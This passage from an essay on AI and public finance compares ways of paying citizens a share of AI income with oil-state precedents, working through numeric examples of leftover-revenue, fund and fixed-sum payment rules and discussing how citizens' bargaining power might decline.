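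Nayebi offers this as a test of institutions, not a forecast. The answer for the United States ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 times depending on operating costs alone, and success on AI benchmarks does not directly measure productivity in the economy. Even so, the model is encouraging in one respect, because people still do more than half of all tasks when the transfer becomes affordable. If that is roughly right, citizens could demand a large transfer while employers and tax collectors still needed them.

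### Three payment rules under strain

How long a transfer lasts also depends on the rule that sets it. Suppose a government has revenue of 100, spends 60 on everything else and pays citizens 40. The table shows what would happen to that 40 under three rules, each with a different shock.

| Rule and shock | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever is left after other spending; revenue falls to 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
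| 4% of a fund's five-year average value; fund falls from 1,000 to 700 | 40 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 28 |
| Fixed sum; prices rise 30% a year (value at starting prices) | 40 | 30.8 | 23.7 | 18.2 | 14.0 | 10.8 |

Paying citizens only what is left after other spending protects schools, hospitals and the rest of the budget. It also stops the government from printing money to cover the transfer, as Iran's did. But recipients have no protection. If revenue were 50 and other spending were 60, they would get nothing. If revenue rose to 150 in a boom, they would get 90.

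The fund's payment falls slowly because the average still includes earlier, better years:

Year 1: 0.04 × (4 × 1,000 + 700) / 5 = 37.6

Year 5: 0.04 × 700 = 28

This gives households time to adjust to a fall in the market, but it does not prevent a permanent loss. Averaging also lets inflation erode the payment. If prices and the fund's value both rose by 30% a year, the payment in the fifth year would be worth only about 25 at starting prices, because the average would include values from years when prices were much lower.

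A fund also takes time to build. A government that saved 40 a year at a return of 4% would need about 18 years to reach 1,000, during which citizens would receive nothing from that money. Sanders's bill would avoid the wait by taking shares at once, but the fund would hold only shares in AI companies. If their value collapsed, tax revenue from AI would probably fall too. A government with revenue of 50 and spending of 60 would be tempted to take the missing 10 from the 37.6 meant for citizens. Alaska's fund reduces this risk by investing around the world.

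A fixed sum is easy to understand and does not fall in a recession. But inflation erodes its value, as Iranians found, unless the government links it to prices. Even a payment that keeps up with prices would shrink as a share of a fast-growing economy. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking a basic income to total output or the stock of capital. None of these links raises revenue, however, and a legislature can usually ignore a formula it has adopted.

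### How AI income differs from oil income

Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which had elections, independent courts and an income tax long before AI. Norway was also an established democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. Alaska is a less reassuring precedent, though its better-paid voters had a reason to prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax. If AI replaced most salaries, far fewer voters would share that preference, and a majority in favour of taxing AI owners might be larger and more united.

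Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would remain effective. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, until neither politicians nor voters could understand the decisions. A government that got little money from ordinary people would also lose less by restricting their rights.

Governments usually own the oil under their land, and the deposits cannot be moved abroad. Private companies own most AI and can transfer patents and profits to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Data centres are harder to move, so some economists propose taxing the land and electricity they use. Growiec and colleagues note that natural resources account for less than 5% of total income, which limits how much such a tax could raise for now.

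Countries that import AI would have a harder time funding transfers, because most of the profits would be made abroad. They could tax the use of AI, but larger transfers might depend on whether the American or Chinese government was willing to share. Their citizens could end up like Jordanians or Palestinians, whose benefits depend partly on foreign governments they cannot vote out.

Strikes would probably be much less effective. Unlike the oil workers of Nigeria and Kuwait, workers whom AI has replaced have no production to stop. Electricians, builders and chip factory employees could still interrupt the supply of computing, at least until robots could do their jobs, but like Kuwait's oil workers, they might strike for their own pay rather than for everyone's transfer.

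Better surveillance would also affect milder forms of resistance, such as online complaints. Complaints about prices seem to have won many Saudis an allowance in 2018, but people may not complain at all if they know that software reads every message. But a ruler who can see discontent early might compensate people before they protest, as the Saudi government did with its higher tariffs in October 2026. Cheap monitoring makes it easier both to deter complaints and to compensate people early, so the ruler's choice would depend on what he or she still needed from citizens.

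### Cheap to support and easy to ignore

The optimistic case is that AI could make revenue rise for a long time, whereas the oil governments that cut benefits did so when revenue fell. If the revenue of 100 in the example grew by 10% a year after inflation, it would reach about 259 in ten years. A transfer that kept its original value of 40 would then take up about 15% of revenue, down from 40%. A government might pay that out of mild goodwill, a wish for calm or habit. AI could also make some services, such as lessons or medical advice, cheaper to provide, so the same payment might give people a better life.

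Growth would not guarantee any of this, since rulers can keep the money for themselves, as Equatorial Guinea's did. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, which would make housing and heating expensive even as other goods became cheap. The official inflation rate might then understate how much a transfer had to rise to keep up with recipients' living costs.

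In the pessimistic case, the government could keep paying the transfer but let it lag behind growth, attach conditions to it or reduce the number of people who qualify. Oil-funded rulers had to consider soldiers, officials and oil workers when they decided what to cut. If AI replaced all three groups, recipients would need another way to resist cuts. Courts and elections might not be enough, since they did not restore the full dividend in Alaska.

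Both cases could be true of the same country. The transfer could be generous by today's standards and cost the government little, while its recipients had almost no influence over its size or over anything else.

If leverage declines in this way, the time to secure a transfer is before AI replaces most workers. Irwin and colleagues argue for passing taxes on AI while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. Citizens could more easily win a payment linked to growth, a fund with varied investments or legal title to a share while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. These protections would make later cuts slower and more visible, though a determined government could still remove them, as Kuwait's emir did when he suspended parts of the constitution.
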